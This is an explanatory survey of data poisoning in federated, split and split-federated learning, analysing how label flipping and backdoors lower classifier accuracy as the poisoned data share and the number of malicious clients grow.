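# Data Poisoning in Federated and Split Learning: How Accuracy Falls with the Share of Poisoned Data and the Number of Malicious Clients

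## How federated and split training work, and where poisoned data enters

Federated learning (FL) and split learning (SL) are two ways for many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, to train one machine-learning model together without sharing their raw data. In FL, each client trains a full copy of the model on its own data, and a central server combines the copies. In SL, each client runs only the first few layers of the model, a server runs the rest, and the clients take turns. A hybrid, split-federated learning (SplitFed), divides the model as SL does but lets the clients work at the same time. Because the raw data stays with the clients in all three methods, no one else can check its quality. If some clients train on deliberately wrong examples, which is called data poisoning, the shared model can get worse for everyone.

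The models are mostly neural networks that classify inputs such as images or heartbeats. The input passes through a stack of layers, each with numerical parameters (weights), and the network outputs a class such as "cat". Training compares this output with the label, which is the answer supplied with each example, and computes the error as a number called the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises for each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step the other way. FL, SL and SplitFed divide this process among machines in different ways, but in all of them a wrong label moves the parameters in a wrong direction.

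### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning under that name, along with its standard combining rule, FedAvg (short for federated averaging). A round begins when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters, $w_t$. Each of those clients cuts its $n_k$ examples into small batches, takes one gradient step per batch, and goes through its data a set number of times. It sends the resulting parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, back to the server. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to its data:

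$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round and $n_{S_t}$ is their total number of examples. A client with 600 of the round's 1,000 examples has a weight of 0.6. These weights also determine how much the honest clients' copies of the model dilute a bad one. The server then draws a new set of clients and repeats the process.

There is a special case worth knowing. Suppose every client takes part and each takes exactly one gradient step on all of its data. Then averaging the models is the same as averaging the gradients $g_k$:

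$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $n$ is the total number of examples. This is one ordinary gradient step on the pooled data. Poisoned examples therefore pull on the model exactly as hard as they would if someone had mixed them into a single central data set. With more local steps the identity breaks down, because each client has already moved some way towards its own data before the server averages.

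Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can produce a bad model if the networks started from different random parameters. McMahan and colleagues found this on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. When both networks started from the same parameters, the averaged model did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this by starting every client in a round from $w_t$.

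### One pass of split learning

SL comes from Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, who had in mind health and finance, where data owners have little computing power and strong reasons not to share. They divide the network at one layer, the cut layer. The client keeps everything up to and including that layer and the server keeps the rest. One pass over a batch goes like this:

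1. The client runs its examples through its own layers. It sends the outputs of the cut layer (the "smashed data") to the server, together with the labels.
2. The server runs the smashed data through the remaining layers, compares the predictions with the labels, and computes the loss.
3. The server works backwards through its own layers, updates them, and sends the client the gradient of the loss with respect to the smashed data.
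4. The client carries on backwards from there and updates its own layers.

When a client finishes, the next one loads the newly trained client-side layers, either from a server or directly from the previous client, and repeats the procedure on its own data. The model passes from client to client without averaging. Gupta and Raskar prove that the result is identical to ordinary training on one machine, provided that the examples arrive in the same order and the starting parameters match. This holds because running the layers in two places computes the same function, and by the chain rule the backward pass gives the same gradients.

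The procedure above reveals the labels to the server, which a hospital may not want. Gupta and Raskar therefore describe a variant in which the client also holds the last layers, so the server sends its output back to the client, which computes the loss. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, proposed a set-up without label sharing for medical institutions. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, call this arrangement U-shaped and the simpler one vanilla. In both, a wrong label produces a misleading gradient that reaches the server's layers. The server computes this gradient from the label it receives in vanilla SL, whereas in U-shaped SL the client computes it and sends it to the server.

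### One round of split-federated learning

Taking turns in split learning is slow because all but one client sit idle. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Mahawaga Arachchige and colleagues, 2022) lets clients train in parallel by using two servers. The main server holds the later layers of the network, and the "fed server" only averages the clients' layers.

All clients begin a round with the same client-side layers. They run their examples up to the cut layer in parallel and send the smashed data and labels to the main server. The main server runs a forward and a backward pass on each client's smashed data and returns the resulting gradient to that client. The clients finish the backward pass, update their layers and send them to the fed server, which averages them with FedAvg and sends the result back to every client.

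The two versions train the later layers differently. In version 1, the main server keeps a separate copy of these layers for each client and averages the copies. In version 2, it keeps one copy and updates it with each client's smashed data in turn, in random order. Version 2 is therefore federated below the cut and sequential above it, so poisoned data may affect the two parts differently.

| | FL | SL | SplitFed |
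|---|---|---|---|
| What a client trains | The full model | The first layers | The first layers |
| Order of clients | Parallel | In turn | Parallel |
| What a client sends | Updated parameters | Smashed data, usually labels; its layers to the next client | Smashed data, usually labels; its layers to the fed server |
| What a server averages | The full model | Nothing | The first layers, and in version 1 the later layers too |

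### Where the poison enters

None of these procedures includes a step for checking the training data. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025) make this point about SplitFed in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, and Shabbir and colleagues similarly argue that SL lacks robust ways to verify the integrity of training.

*HealSplit* (2025), which proposes a defense for SplitFed, lists the labels, the inputs, the smashed data and the client's parameters as places where a malicious client can attack, alone or in combination, and classifies all of these attacks as data poisoning. Most of the literature defines the term more narrowly, and *GShield* (2025) gives a clear version of the distinction. In data poisoning, the client corrupts its examples and then follows the training procedure exactly. In model poisoning, it tampers with what it sends, so the server receives parameters or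 gradients that no honest computation produced. Tampering with smashed data is closer to model poisoning, and Khan and Michalas (2025) classify it that way in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a review of attacks on SL.

A data poisoner has much less control over the update than a model poisoner, who writes it directly. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. Someone who can only choose the data cannot get any other value, while someone who writes the update can put in a million. But a model poisoner has to break into the software on each device, whereas a data poisoner only has to feed it bad examples, so data poisoning could plausibly reach more clients.

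The simplest data poisoning is label flipping, which changes labels and leaves the inputs alone. (There is also a "clean-label" kind, which does the reverse: the attacker subtly alters the inputs and keeps the labels correct.) Flipping comes in two forms:

- **Targeted** flipping relabels one class as another. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, studied this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and dog. In one of their settings the malicious clients label every airplane as a bird.
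- **Untargeted** flipping changes labels across the board, either at random or all to a single class. The aim is a model that is worse at everything.

A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern added to an image. *FAROS* (2026) describes a backdoored model as giving the attacker's chosen output on those inputs and behaving normally on clean ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues separate artificial triggers like this pattern from semantic triggers, which occur naturally (their example is cars with stripes in the background). An attacker can plant a backdoor with either kind of trigger through the data or the update.

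Of these, only untargeted attacks can lower overall accuracy without limit, whether they work through data or through updates. A backdoor that works as intended leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. Targeted flipping has an intermediate effect. If a test set has ten classes of equal size, a model that gets one class entirely wrong and the others right still scores 90%. Tolpegin and colleagues found that targeted flipping had little effect on other classes in practice. With 10% of clients malicious, the recall of all the classes not involved in the flip changed by at most 0.34% on CIFAR-10.

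Published findings differ on how much untargeted data poisoning reduces accuracy. *XFED* (2026) focuses on model poisoning instead, on the grounds that data poisoning has proved only minimally effective at reducing the global model's accuracy. Yet Zahir Ismail and Shukla (2023), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*, the preprint of the 2025 article, found that a classifier lost well over half of its accuracy when labels were flipped. Much of this difference is related to the amount of poisoned data, which can be hard to determine from a paper.

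### What an experimenter can vary

The number that papers usually lead with is the malicious client share, meaning malicious clients divided by all clients. It tells a reader little without the poisoned fraction, $p_k$, which is the share of a malicious client's own examples that are corrupt. The client's data weight, $n_k/n$, matters as well. Together they give the pooled poisoned share, the corrupt part of everyone's data taken as one heap:

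$$\text{pooled poisoned share} = \sum_{k \text{ malicious}} \frac{n_k}{n}\, p_k$$

If all clients hold equal amounts of data and every malicious client poisons the same fraction of its data, the poisoned share of the total training data equals the share of clients that are malicious times the fraction each of them poisons.

The share of clients that are malicious can differ widely from the share of the pooled data that is poisoned. Tolpegin and colleagues by default made 5 of 50 clients (10%) malicious and spread the data evenly. Each malicious client flipped the labels of one class out of ten, so about 10% of its examples were wrong, and about 1% of the pooled data was poisoned. In Zahir Ismail and Shukla's harshest heartbeat experiment, 2 of 5 clients (40%) were malicious and replaced all their labels with a single class. This poisoned slightly less than 40% of the pooled data, because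 some examples already had that label. Their experiment had four times the share of malicious clients but nearly forty times the share of poisoned data.

Reporting is still incomplete in some recent work. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), a benchmark of more than a dozen attacks, varies a "poison ratio" from 1 to 10% in its main backdoor tests. Its appendix does not specify the local poisoned fraction where that fraction differs between attacks. The results are still useful for seeing the shape of a curve, but they are hard to compare with those of other papers.

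A client with a lot of data can have a large influence in FL, because FedAvg weights each client's update by the amount of data it holds. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a malicious client to hold up to 100 times as much data as the average client. If 999 honest clients hold equal amounts of data and one malicious client holds 100 times as much as each of them, the malicious client carries about 9% of the total weight, although it is only 0.1% of the clients.

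The effect of an attack also depends on how often the server selects malicious clients. Tolpegin and colleagues drew 5 of their 50 clients in each round. If the draw is uniform and 5 of the 50 are malicious, about 58% of rounds contain no malicious client. In a round that contains one, that client supplies a fifth of the average. The attack therefore disrupts training intermittently, and the final accuracy depends partly on whether the last draw happens to include a malicious client. An attacker can raise the chance of selection by, for example, keeping devices plugged in and online during the day, when many honest phones are in use and off their chargers. To study this, Tolpegin and colleagues added an availability parameter, the probability that any given place in a round goes to a malicious client, and tried values from 0.6 to 0.9.

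Timing matters for the same reason. Tolpegin and colleagues trained for 200 rounds and compared attacks that stopped at round 75 with attacks that began then. Shejwalkar and colleagues also distinguish between poisoning the data once before training and adapting the attack during training. They consider the adaptive version unrealistic for an attacker who can only poison data, because that attacker never sees the current model and so has nothing to adapt to.

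In SL and SplitFed, an experimenter can also move the cut layer, which changes how much of the network the clients hold. In every method, it matters how the data differs between clients. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client holds a random sample of the whole, and non-IID when the clients' distributions differ, as they do on real phones. McMahan and colleagues created an extreme non-IID split of MNIST by sorting the images by digit and dealing them out so that most of the 100 clients had images of only two digits. Under such a split, an honest client's update can look very odd, which makes it harder to tell from a malicious one.

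### How to measure the damage

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly. The accuracy drop is accuracy without the attack minus accuracy with it, in percentage points. The relative drop is the accuracy drop divided by accuracy without the attack. Papers often confuse the two drops, so a worked example is useful.

The heartbeat experiment of Zahir Ismail and Shukla used SplitFed to sort electrocardiogram signals into five types of beat. With 2 of the 5 clients malicious and untargeted flipping, accuracy fell from 88.87% to 33.87%. The accuracy drop is

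$$88.87 - 33.87 = 55.00 \text{ points}$$

and the relative drop is

$$\frac{55.00}{88.87} \approx 0.6189, \text{ or about } 62\%.$$

The paper reports this as a 61.89% drop in accuracy, measured relative to the starting accuracy. Reading the figure as percentage points would put the final accuracy at about 27%, which is seven points too low. With the cut layer moved, accuracy fell from 88.89% to 26.50%, a relative drop of 70.19%, but the paper reports 71.31%. The discrepancy is small and may only be a typing error, but it is safer to compare the accuracies themselves.

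Overall accuracy can hide a targeted attack almost completely, so studies of targeted flipping also report the recall of the attacked class. Recall is the share of the examples truly in a class that the model recognises as such:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

With ten classes of equal size, a 50-point fall in one class's recall lowers overall accuracy by only 5 points if nothing else changes. For this reason, Tolpegin and colleagues plot the two measures on scales that differ by a factor of ten.

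Recall can also be misleading. In the heartbeat study, untargeted flipping lowered recall for four of the five classes, to 0.15 or less in three of them, but raised it from 0.50 to 0.97 for the fifth. Precision for that class (the share of the model's guesses of that class that were right) fell from 0.40 to 0.10, so recall rose because the model was assigning almost every beat to the class, not because it had become better at recognising those beats.

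The success rate of a backdoor is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. It should be reported with clean accuracy, especially in tests of a defence. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of FL, describes defences that bring backdoor success to near zero without reducing clean accuracy, and others that reduce clean accuracy by about 1 to 3 points. The review could not assess the reduction for one other defence, because the original work reported accuracy only under attack.

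## How averaging dilutes poisoned data in federated learning

When every client takes one gradient step per round, FedAvg matches training on the pooled data, so the damage depends on the pooled poisoned share and not on which clients hold the poison. To see how that share enters the average, split client $k$'s gradient into a part from its clean examples and a part from its corrupt ones:

$$g_k = (1-p_k)\,c_k + p_k\,b_k$$

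Here $c_k$ is the average gradient over the clean examples, $b_k$ is the average over the corrupt ones, and the poisoned fraction $p_k$ is zero for an honest client. Since $n_k p_k$ is just the number of corrupt examples that the client holds, FedAvg gives every example the same weight, $1/n$, and the weighted average becomes

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k = (1-q)\,c + q\,b, \qquad q = \sum_{k\ \text{malicious}} \frac{n_k}{n}\,p_k$$

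where $c$ and $b$ are averages over all the clean and all the corrupt examples, and $q$ is the pooled poisoned share. McMahan and colleagues started from this one-step case and arrived at FedAvg by letting clients take more steps before averaging.

Poisoned data still affects training when $q$ is small. Once the model is good, clean examples produce small gradients because the model already gets them right, while flipped examples produce large ones. Training settles where $(1-q)\,c$ and $q\,b$ cancel. With few flipped labels, that point is usually close to the clean solution, and the model gives the same answers with somewhat less confidence.

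### Equal shares, unequal outcomes

Take ten clients with 1,000 examples each. In one case, a single client flips all its labels. In another, five clients each flip a fifth of theirs. Both cases put 1,000 wrong labels among 10,000 examples:

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\times 1 = 10\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5\times\tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{1}{5} = 10\%$$

With one gradient step per round and similar data on every client, the two attacks should do about the same damage. With more steps they may not, because averaging no longer matches pooled training. For two steps, the gap is easy to write down. Let $H_k$ be the matrix of second derivatives of client $k$'s loss, which describes how its gradient changes as the parameters move, and let $g$ and $H$ be the data-weighted averages of $g_k$ and $H_k$. To second order in the step size $\eta$, the averaged model differs from the one that two steps on the pooled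 data would give by

$$\eta^2\left(\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} H_k g_k - H g\right)$$

The bracket is zero if all clients hold the same mix of data, but generally nonzero if their mixes differ, because an average of products need not equal the product of the averages. Non-IID data creates such differences even without an attack, and concentrating the poisoned data on one client can create more.

A toy model with one parameter, $z$, illustrates the effect on the ten clients. The model gives the right label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A client with 80% correct labels minimises its loss at $z = \ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. A client with only correct labels would keep increasing $z$ indefinitely, so we assume that its training in a round ends at $z = 4$. We also assume that the client with only wrong labels ends at $z = -4$.

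- One fully flipped client gives an average of $(9\times 4 - 4)/10 = 3.2$, or 96% confidence in the right label.
- Five clients with a fifth flipped give $(5\times 4 + 5\times 1.39)/10 \approx 2.69$, or 94%.
- Training to the end on the pooled data gives $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, or 90%.

All three models answer correctly, but they differ. Concentrating the poison does less harm here, though it would do more harm if the clean client stopped at 2 and the flipped one at −2.

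Non-IID data can make a much bigger difference. Suppose the data has ten classes of equal size and the one malicious client holds every example of one class. By flipping its labels, it poisons 10% of the pooled data and leaves no correctly labeled examples of that class. Five clients that each flip a random fifth of their labels also poison 10% of the pooled data, but they cannot corrupt more than about a fifth of any class.

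*Poison to Detect* (2025) puts the pooled share and the effect of local training into one bound. Its setting is unusual, because the clients who flip labels are honest. They do it to check on the server: if the model that comes back still reproduces a client's private flips, the server probably did not average it with everyone else's. Each of these clients flips a fraction $\alpha$ of its rarest class. If there are $K$ classes and the flipping clients hold a share $f$ of the data, the accuracy drop is at most

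$$C\cdot\frac{f\alpha}{K} + O(\eta^2 E^2 \Delta)$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant, $E$ is the number of local steps, and $\Delta$ measures how far the clients' gradients lie from the overall gradient. The fraction $f\alpha/K$ is an upper limit on the pooled poisoned share. The other term contains no $\alpha$ at all, so it describes a cost of local training on uneven data that clients pay even when nobody flips anything.

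The experiments agree with the bound reasonably well. On pathology images in nine classes, 10 of 20 clients flipped the labels of 35% of their rarest class, which is at most 1.9% of the pooled data, and accuracy stayed about 2 points below the baseline. When they flipped 10% of the class, or at most 0.6% of the pooled data, the loss of accuracy was negligible. Since $C$ is unknown, these results can check only the bound's order of magnitude.

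### Why the curve can be flat and then steep

A classifier with unlimited data and perfect training would give each kind of input the label that is most common for it in the training data. Wrong labels would not change its answer until one of them became more common than the right label, and then the classifier would switch entirely to that wrong label.

Where that point lies depends on where the wrong labels go. Let $r$ be the flipped share of a class. If all the flips go to one wrong class, the right label keeps a share of $1-r$ and the wrong one has $r$, so the answer changes when

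$$r > 1-r, \quad\text{i.e.}\quad r > 50\%$$

If the flips spread evenly over the $K-1$ wrong classes, each of these gets only $r/(K-1)$, and the answer changes when

$$\frac{r}{K-1} > 1-r, \quad\text{i.e.}\quad r > \frac{K-1}{K}$$

With ten classes, that is 90%. By this reasoning, if ten equal clients have IID data, five of them could flip nearly all their labels to a single class without lowering the ideal model's accuracy.

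Real models lose accuracy well before that, partly because their training data is finite. Even if only 40% of labels are wrong overall, some small groups of similar inputs will by chance have mostly wrong labels. A simple example is a model that labels each test input by a majority vote among the $m$ most similar training examples. The table gives the share of test inputs this model gets wrong when there are two possible labels and the flips are random.

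| Flipped share | $m=1$ | $m=5$ | $m=25$ | $m=101$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 2% | under 1% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |

When a model bases each prediction on many training examples, its accuracy stays flat as the share of wrong labels grows, then drops sharply at 50%. Accuracy falls linearly from the start if the model only copies the label of the nearest training example. Neural networks can behave either way, because a large network trained for long enough can fit individual wrong labels.

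This helps explain why some experiments found no flat stretch. In *Quantifying the Impact of Label Noise on Federated Learning*, Ke, Huang and Liu (2022) found that the global model's accuracy fell linearly with the level of label noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and that the model tended to overfit when noise was high. They also derived an upper bound on the error that is linear in the noise, but the bound alone doesn't show that actual losses are linear. *Price of Stability in Quality-Aware Federated Learning* (2023) also reports a linear loss under random flipping, with overfitting at a noise rate of 0.2. Both results fit the linear pattern expected from the $m=1$ column.

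Models also misclassify ambiguous inputs at a lower share of poisoned data. Suppose honest annotators would label a blurry photo "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time, and an attacker relabels cats as dogs. Once the attacker has flipped 29% of the cat labels, most labels for such photos are "dog", because $0.7\times(1-0.29)$ is slightly less than $0.3 + 0.7\times 0.29$. Training also stops after a limited number of rounds, and label noise slows it down, as *Price of Stability* found too, so a poisoned model may simply have made less progress by then.

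In *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Englund and colleagues (2022) split CIFAR-10 equally among ten clients, poisoned two of them, and looked for the amount of poisoning that would lower accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points. The model trained without poisoning scored 80.4%, and its accuracy varied by around 0.2 points between runs.

- Giving random labels to 900 of every 2,500 images on both clients cost 1.4 points. That is 7.2% of the pooled data, or about 6.5% wrong labels, since a random draw from ten labels hits the right one a tenth of the time.
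- Relabelling one whole class as another on both clients, which is about 2% of the pooled data, cost 0.06 points. This is well within the variation between runs.
- Relabelling one whole class at random, again about 2% of the data, cost 2.1 points.

The last result does not fit the threshold argument. Under that argument, random labels should be easier to outvote than labels that all agree, and poisoning 2% of the data should do less harm than poisoning 7%. One reason for the tiny loss in the class-to-class attack is that recall fell by about 11 points for one class but rose by 11 for another, so the changes cancelled out. This does not explain the 2.1-point loss. The results show that overall accuracy at these low shares depends on the kind of flip as well as the number.

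The clearest test of the majority threshold is recent. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, took an image model that already recognised ten kinds of sketch with about 97.6% accuracy, froze everything except its last layer, and let ten clients with non-IID data train that layer for 50 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. The clients held very different numbers of circles, so the malicious client share and the flipped share of the class came apart:

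| Malicious clients | Share of circles relabelled | Test circles classified as donuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

Three malicious clients did damage because they happened to hold most of the circles, while five that held half of all the training data had no effect. The poisoned share of the pooled data would also understate the harm to the class, since relabelling every circle in the federation corrupts only 11% of the data. For a targeted attack, the relevant measure is the poisoned share of the attacked class.

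With 64% of circles relabelled as donuts, an ideal classifier would have called every circle a donut. The actual model mislabelled only about one circle in eight, but its training had started from a good model and it was still getting worse when training ended. The clients' drawings were also deliberately hard examples, whereas most of the test circles had been in the original clean training set. The experiment took no measurements between 21% and 64%, so the results are consistent with a threshold at 50% but don't show exactly where it is.

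The same clients also planted a backdoor, a small white pattern in the corner of a sketch that was meant to make the model classify any drawing as a donut. The backdoor's success rate showed no comparable threshold, rising from 0.7% when 2% of all training examples carried the pattern to 22% at 6.8%, 31% at 10% and 55% at 20%. The majority argument suggests that this is because honest clients have no sketches with the pattern, so no correctly labelled examples directly contradict the malicious ones.

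### When the server draws only some of the clients

In large federations, the server trains with a few clients at a time, so the poisoned share changes from round to round. If $M$ of $N$ clients are malicious and the server draws $m$ of them at random, the probability that a round contains at least one malicious client is

$$1 - \binom{N-M}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}$$

If 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious and the server picks 50 at random each round, about 40% of rounds include at least one malicious client. Most of those rounds include exactly one, whose update makes up 2% of the average if all clients hold equal amounts of data. About 9% of all rounds include two or more. The other 60% include none, and in those rounds the honest clients can undo some of the harm from earlier ones.

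Sampling clients each round leaves the long-run average share of poisoned data unchanged, at 1% if the malicious clients flip everything. It does make the share vary from round to round, most of all when few clients take part and the poison is concentrated in a few of them. In the ten-client example, if the server draws two clients per round, the poisoned share averages 10% whether one client flips everything or five clients each flip a fifth. The single fully flipped client is drawn in a fifth of the rounds and then supplies half the data, while with five partly flipped clients the share in a round never exceeds 20%.

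For weak attacks these swings seem to matter little. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of clients per round with 1% of clients malicious and found no noticeable effect on untargeted data poisoning. The exception was model poisoning against plain averaging, where one compromised client in one round was enough to stop further learning.

### Does the number of malicious clients matter more than the amount of poison?

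In their review of earlier work on e-health security, Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026, *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*) state that the number of malicious clients has a greater impact than the concentration of poisoned data. They do not test this themselves but cite Soubih, Lahmer and colleagues (2025, *Towards Robust Federated Learning*), who trained a model on images of blood cells with 50 clients, five per round.

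Soubih and colleagues ran two sweeps. In one, they held the share of malicious clients at 30% and raised the poisoned fraction of those clients' data from 0 to 80%. In the other, they held the poisoned fraction at 80% and raised the share of malicious clients from 0 to 50%. Accuracy fell more in the second sweep, and they concluded that the number of malicious clients matters more than the poisoned fraction. But if clients hold roughly equal amounts of data, the second sweep also poisoned a larger share of all clients' data, up to 40% compared with 24% in the first. The two sweeps have the same overall poisoned share only at the one setting they have in common.

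Arithmetic alone produces the same impression. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, the poisoned share of the pooled data is the share of clients that are malicious times the fraction of their data that is poisoned. Starting from 30% malicious clients with 80% of their data poisoned, raising the client share by 10 points adds 8 points to the pooled share, while raising the poisoned fraction by 10 points adds only 3. Whenever the poisoned fraction is larger than the client share, adding a point to the client share will look more harmful than adding a point to the poisoned fraction, even if accuracy depends only on their product.

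A fair test holds the pooled share fixed and changes how many clients carry it. Most studies vary only the client share and so cannot provide one. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) does, although its experiments had a different purpose. They cover two tasks with two classes each, telling spam from ordinary text messages and telling malicious Android apps from harmless ones. There were 200 clients, 20 per round. One series of runs varied the share of clients that flipped all their labels. Another kept 40% of clients malicious and varied the fraction of labels they flipped. Pairing up the runs gives these accuracy drops, in percentage points:

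| Pooled share (approximate) | Spam: fewer clients, all labels flipped | Spam: 40% of clients, some labels flipped | Malware: fewer clients, all labels flipped | Malware: 40% of clients, some labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.21 |
| 20% | 9.68 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| 30% | 41.83 | 45.79 | 3.25 | 1.54 |

The larger group of malicious clients did slightly more damage in three of the six pairs and less in the other three. The differences are small compared with the noise. The 9.68-point drop has a standard deviation of 14.53, and the study gives two figures, 8.01 and 9.27 points, for the malware model when 40% of clients flipped all their labels. In a further run with 20 organisations, ten times as many malicious clients did no more harm when the pooled share of poisoned data was the same. The effect was negligible when all the organisations flipped 10% of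 their labels. When 10% of the organisations flipped all their labels, spam accuracy fell by 0.91 points and malware accuracy by 0.62.

*Price of Stability* also supports this. At the same average noise rate, accuracy did not differ significantly between even and uneven noise across clients. On this evidence, the claim about client numbers is wrong as a general rule, at least for plain FedAvg and random or symmetric flips.

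In the spam results, accuracy also stays flat and then falls steeply, but the fall comes too early. With all labels flipped on 40% of clients, accuracy dropped by 98.58 points to zero. A model that had learned nothing would score about 50% on this balanced data, so either this model inverted every answer or something went wrong in training or scoring. The run with 20 organisations, all of which took part in every round, ended near 49%, which is more plausible.

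Client sampling may account for part of the early collapse in accuracy. If the 200 clients had held equal amounts of data, malicious clients would have been a majority in about 12% of rounds. But their data sets varied greatly in size, and under the distribution used in the study, flipped labels would outnumber correct ones in about a quarter of rounds. Sampling can't be the full explanation, because accuracy still fell by 46 points when the same clients flipped only 75% of their labels, and flipped labels would then have outnumbered correct ones in only about 4% of rounds. The pooled share of flipped labels also doesn't explain why the malware model lost so much less accuracy than the spam model.

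The equal-share rule is least reliable when clients hold different classes. In *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (2021), Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish four models of Raspberry Pi computer by how long they took to run a function. Five organisations took part, and some had only one or two of the four models. One, two or three of the organisations replaced 25, 50, 75 or 100% of their labels with random wrong ones.

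FedAvg kept its accuracy above 0.9 when malicious organisations flipped up to half of their labels, even when there were three of them. When they flipped 75% or more, accuracy collapsed, in some cases to nearly zero, and a single malicious organisation was enough to bring it down to between 0.2 and 0.4. If the organisations had held equal amounts of data, that one organisation would have poisoned at most 20% of the pool. Three organisations that flipped half their labels would have poisoned 30% and done far less harm. So the share of labels each malicious organisation flipped mattered more here than the number of malicious organisations, which is the reverse of the claim that Alruwaili and Moulahi repeat.

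The point at which accuracy collapses fits the majority argument when applied to each organisation separately. If a malicious organisation spreads its flips over three wrong labels, the right label remains the most common in its data until it has flipped 75% of its labels. Its model therefore gives mostly right answers until that point and mostly wrong ones after it. If the organisation also holds most of the examples of a particular device, the others have little data to correct its errors on that device.

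## Measured accuracy loss in federated learning as malicious clients increase

Most of the newer experiments on label flipping cite the 2020 study by Tolpegin and colleagues, which measured the damage with seven different shares of malicious clients, from 2% to 50%. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. As in the default setting described earlier, 50 clients split the data equally, the server drew five of them in each round, and malicious clients relabelled one class as another. The results are averages over ten runs of each setting.

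Overall accuracy fell slowly as the share of malicious clients rose. When 40% of the clients labelled all their dogs as cats, CIFAR-10 accuracy dropped from 78.3% to 74.4%, but recall for dogs had fallen to zero. The table gives the fall in recall of the relabelled class, in percentage points, for three of the six class pairs in the study. The second column is calculated from the random selection of clients and gives the share of rounds in which at least three of the five selected clients are malicious.

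| Malicious clients | Rounds with a malicious majority | Dogs relabelled as cats | Trousers relabelled as dresses | Shirts relabelled as T-shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 4% | 0% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | under 1% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 5% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 15% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 31% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 69.2 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

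Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that even a small share of malicious clients can significantly reduce the usefulness of the model. This is defensible for single classes, since recall for the coat class in Fashion-MNIST fell by about 7 points when 4% of clients were malicious. The conclusion is too strong for overall accuracy, because a 7-point loss in one of ten classes lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.7 points.

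The curve for trousers is nearly flat up to 20% and then drops by 38 points, while the curve for shirts falls more evenly. This roughly fits the majority argument for an easy class and a hard one. Few other items in the data look like trousers, and the model recognised 96% of them when no malicious client took part in the last round. Shirts are easy to mistake for T-shirts, so a smaller share of wrong labels can change how the model classifies the doubtful ones.

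Client sampling may explain why trouser recall drops well before half of the labels are wrong. If recall collapsed only when the last round had a malicious majority, the expected loss would be about 5 points with 20% malicious clients, 15 with 30%, 30 with 40% and 48 with 50%. The measured losses were 2, 40, 45 and 42 points. The biggest mismatch, at 30%, could be chance, because about four collapsed runs out of ten would produce it, and one or two were expected. Dog recall doesn't fit this explanation, because it averaged zero, so all ten runs ended at zero, although only about three should have ended on a malicious majority.

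It is also hard to predict which class will suffer most. With 40% of clients malicious, relabelling airplanes as birds cut the CIFAR-10 model's recall for airplanes by 73 points, while relabelling dogs as cats cut its recall for dogs by 69 points, to zero. Airplanes lost more even though dogs looked like the easier target, since without an attack the model mistook 200 dogs for cats but only 16 airplanes for birds.

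### How overall accuracy hides the loss of a class

With $K$ classes of equal size, overall accuracy is the average of the class recalls, so

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta\,\text{recall}_k$$

If recall on one class falls from 100% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by only five percentage points with ten classes and by half a point with 100 classes.

The results of the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis closely match this arithmetic. When every client was malicious, losing 97.8% of the circles should have lowered overall accuracy by 9.78 points, and it fell by 9.70.

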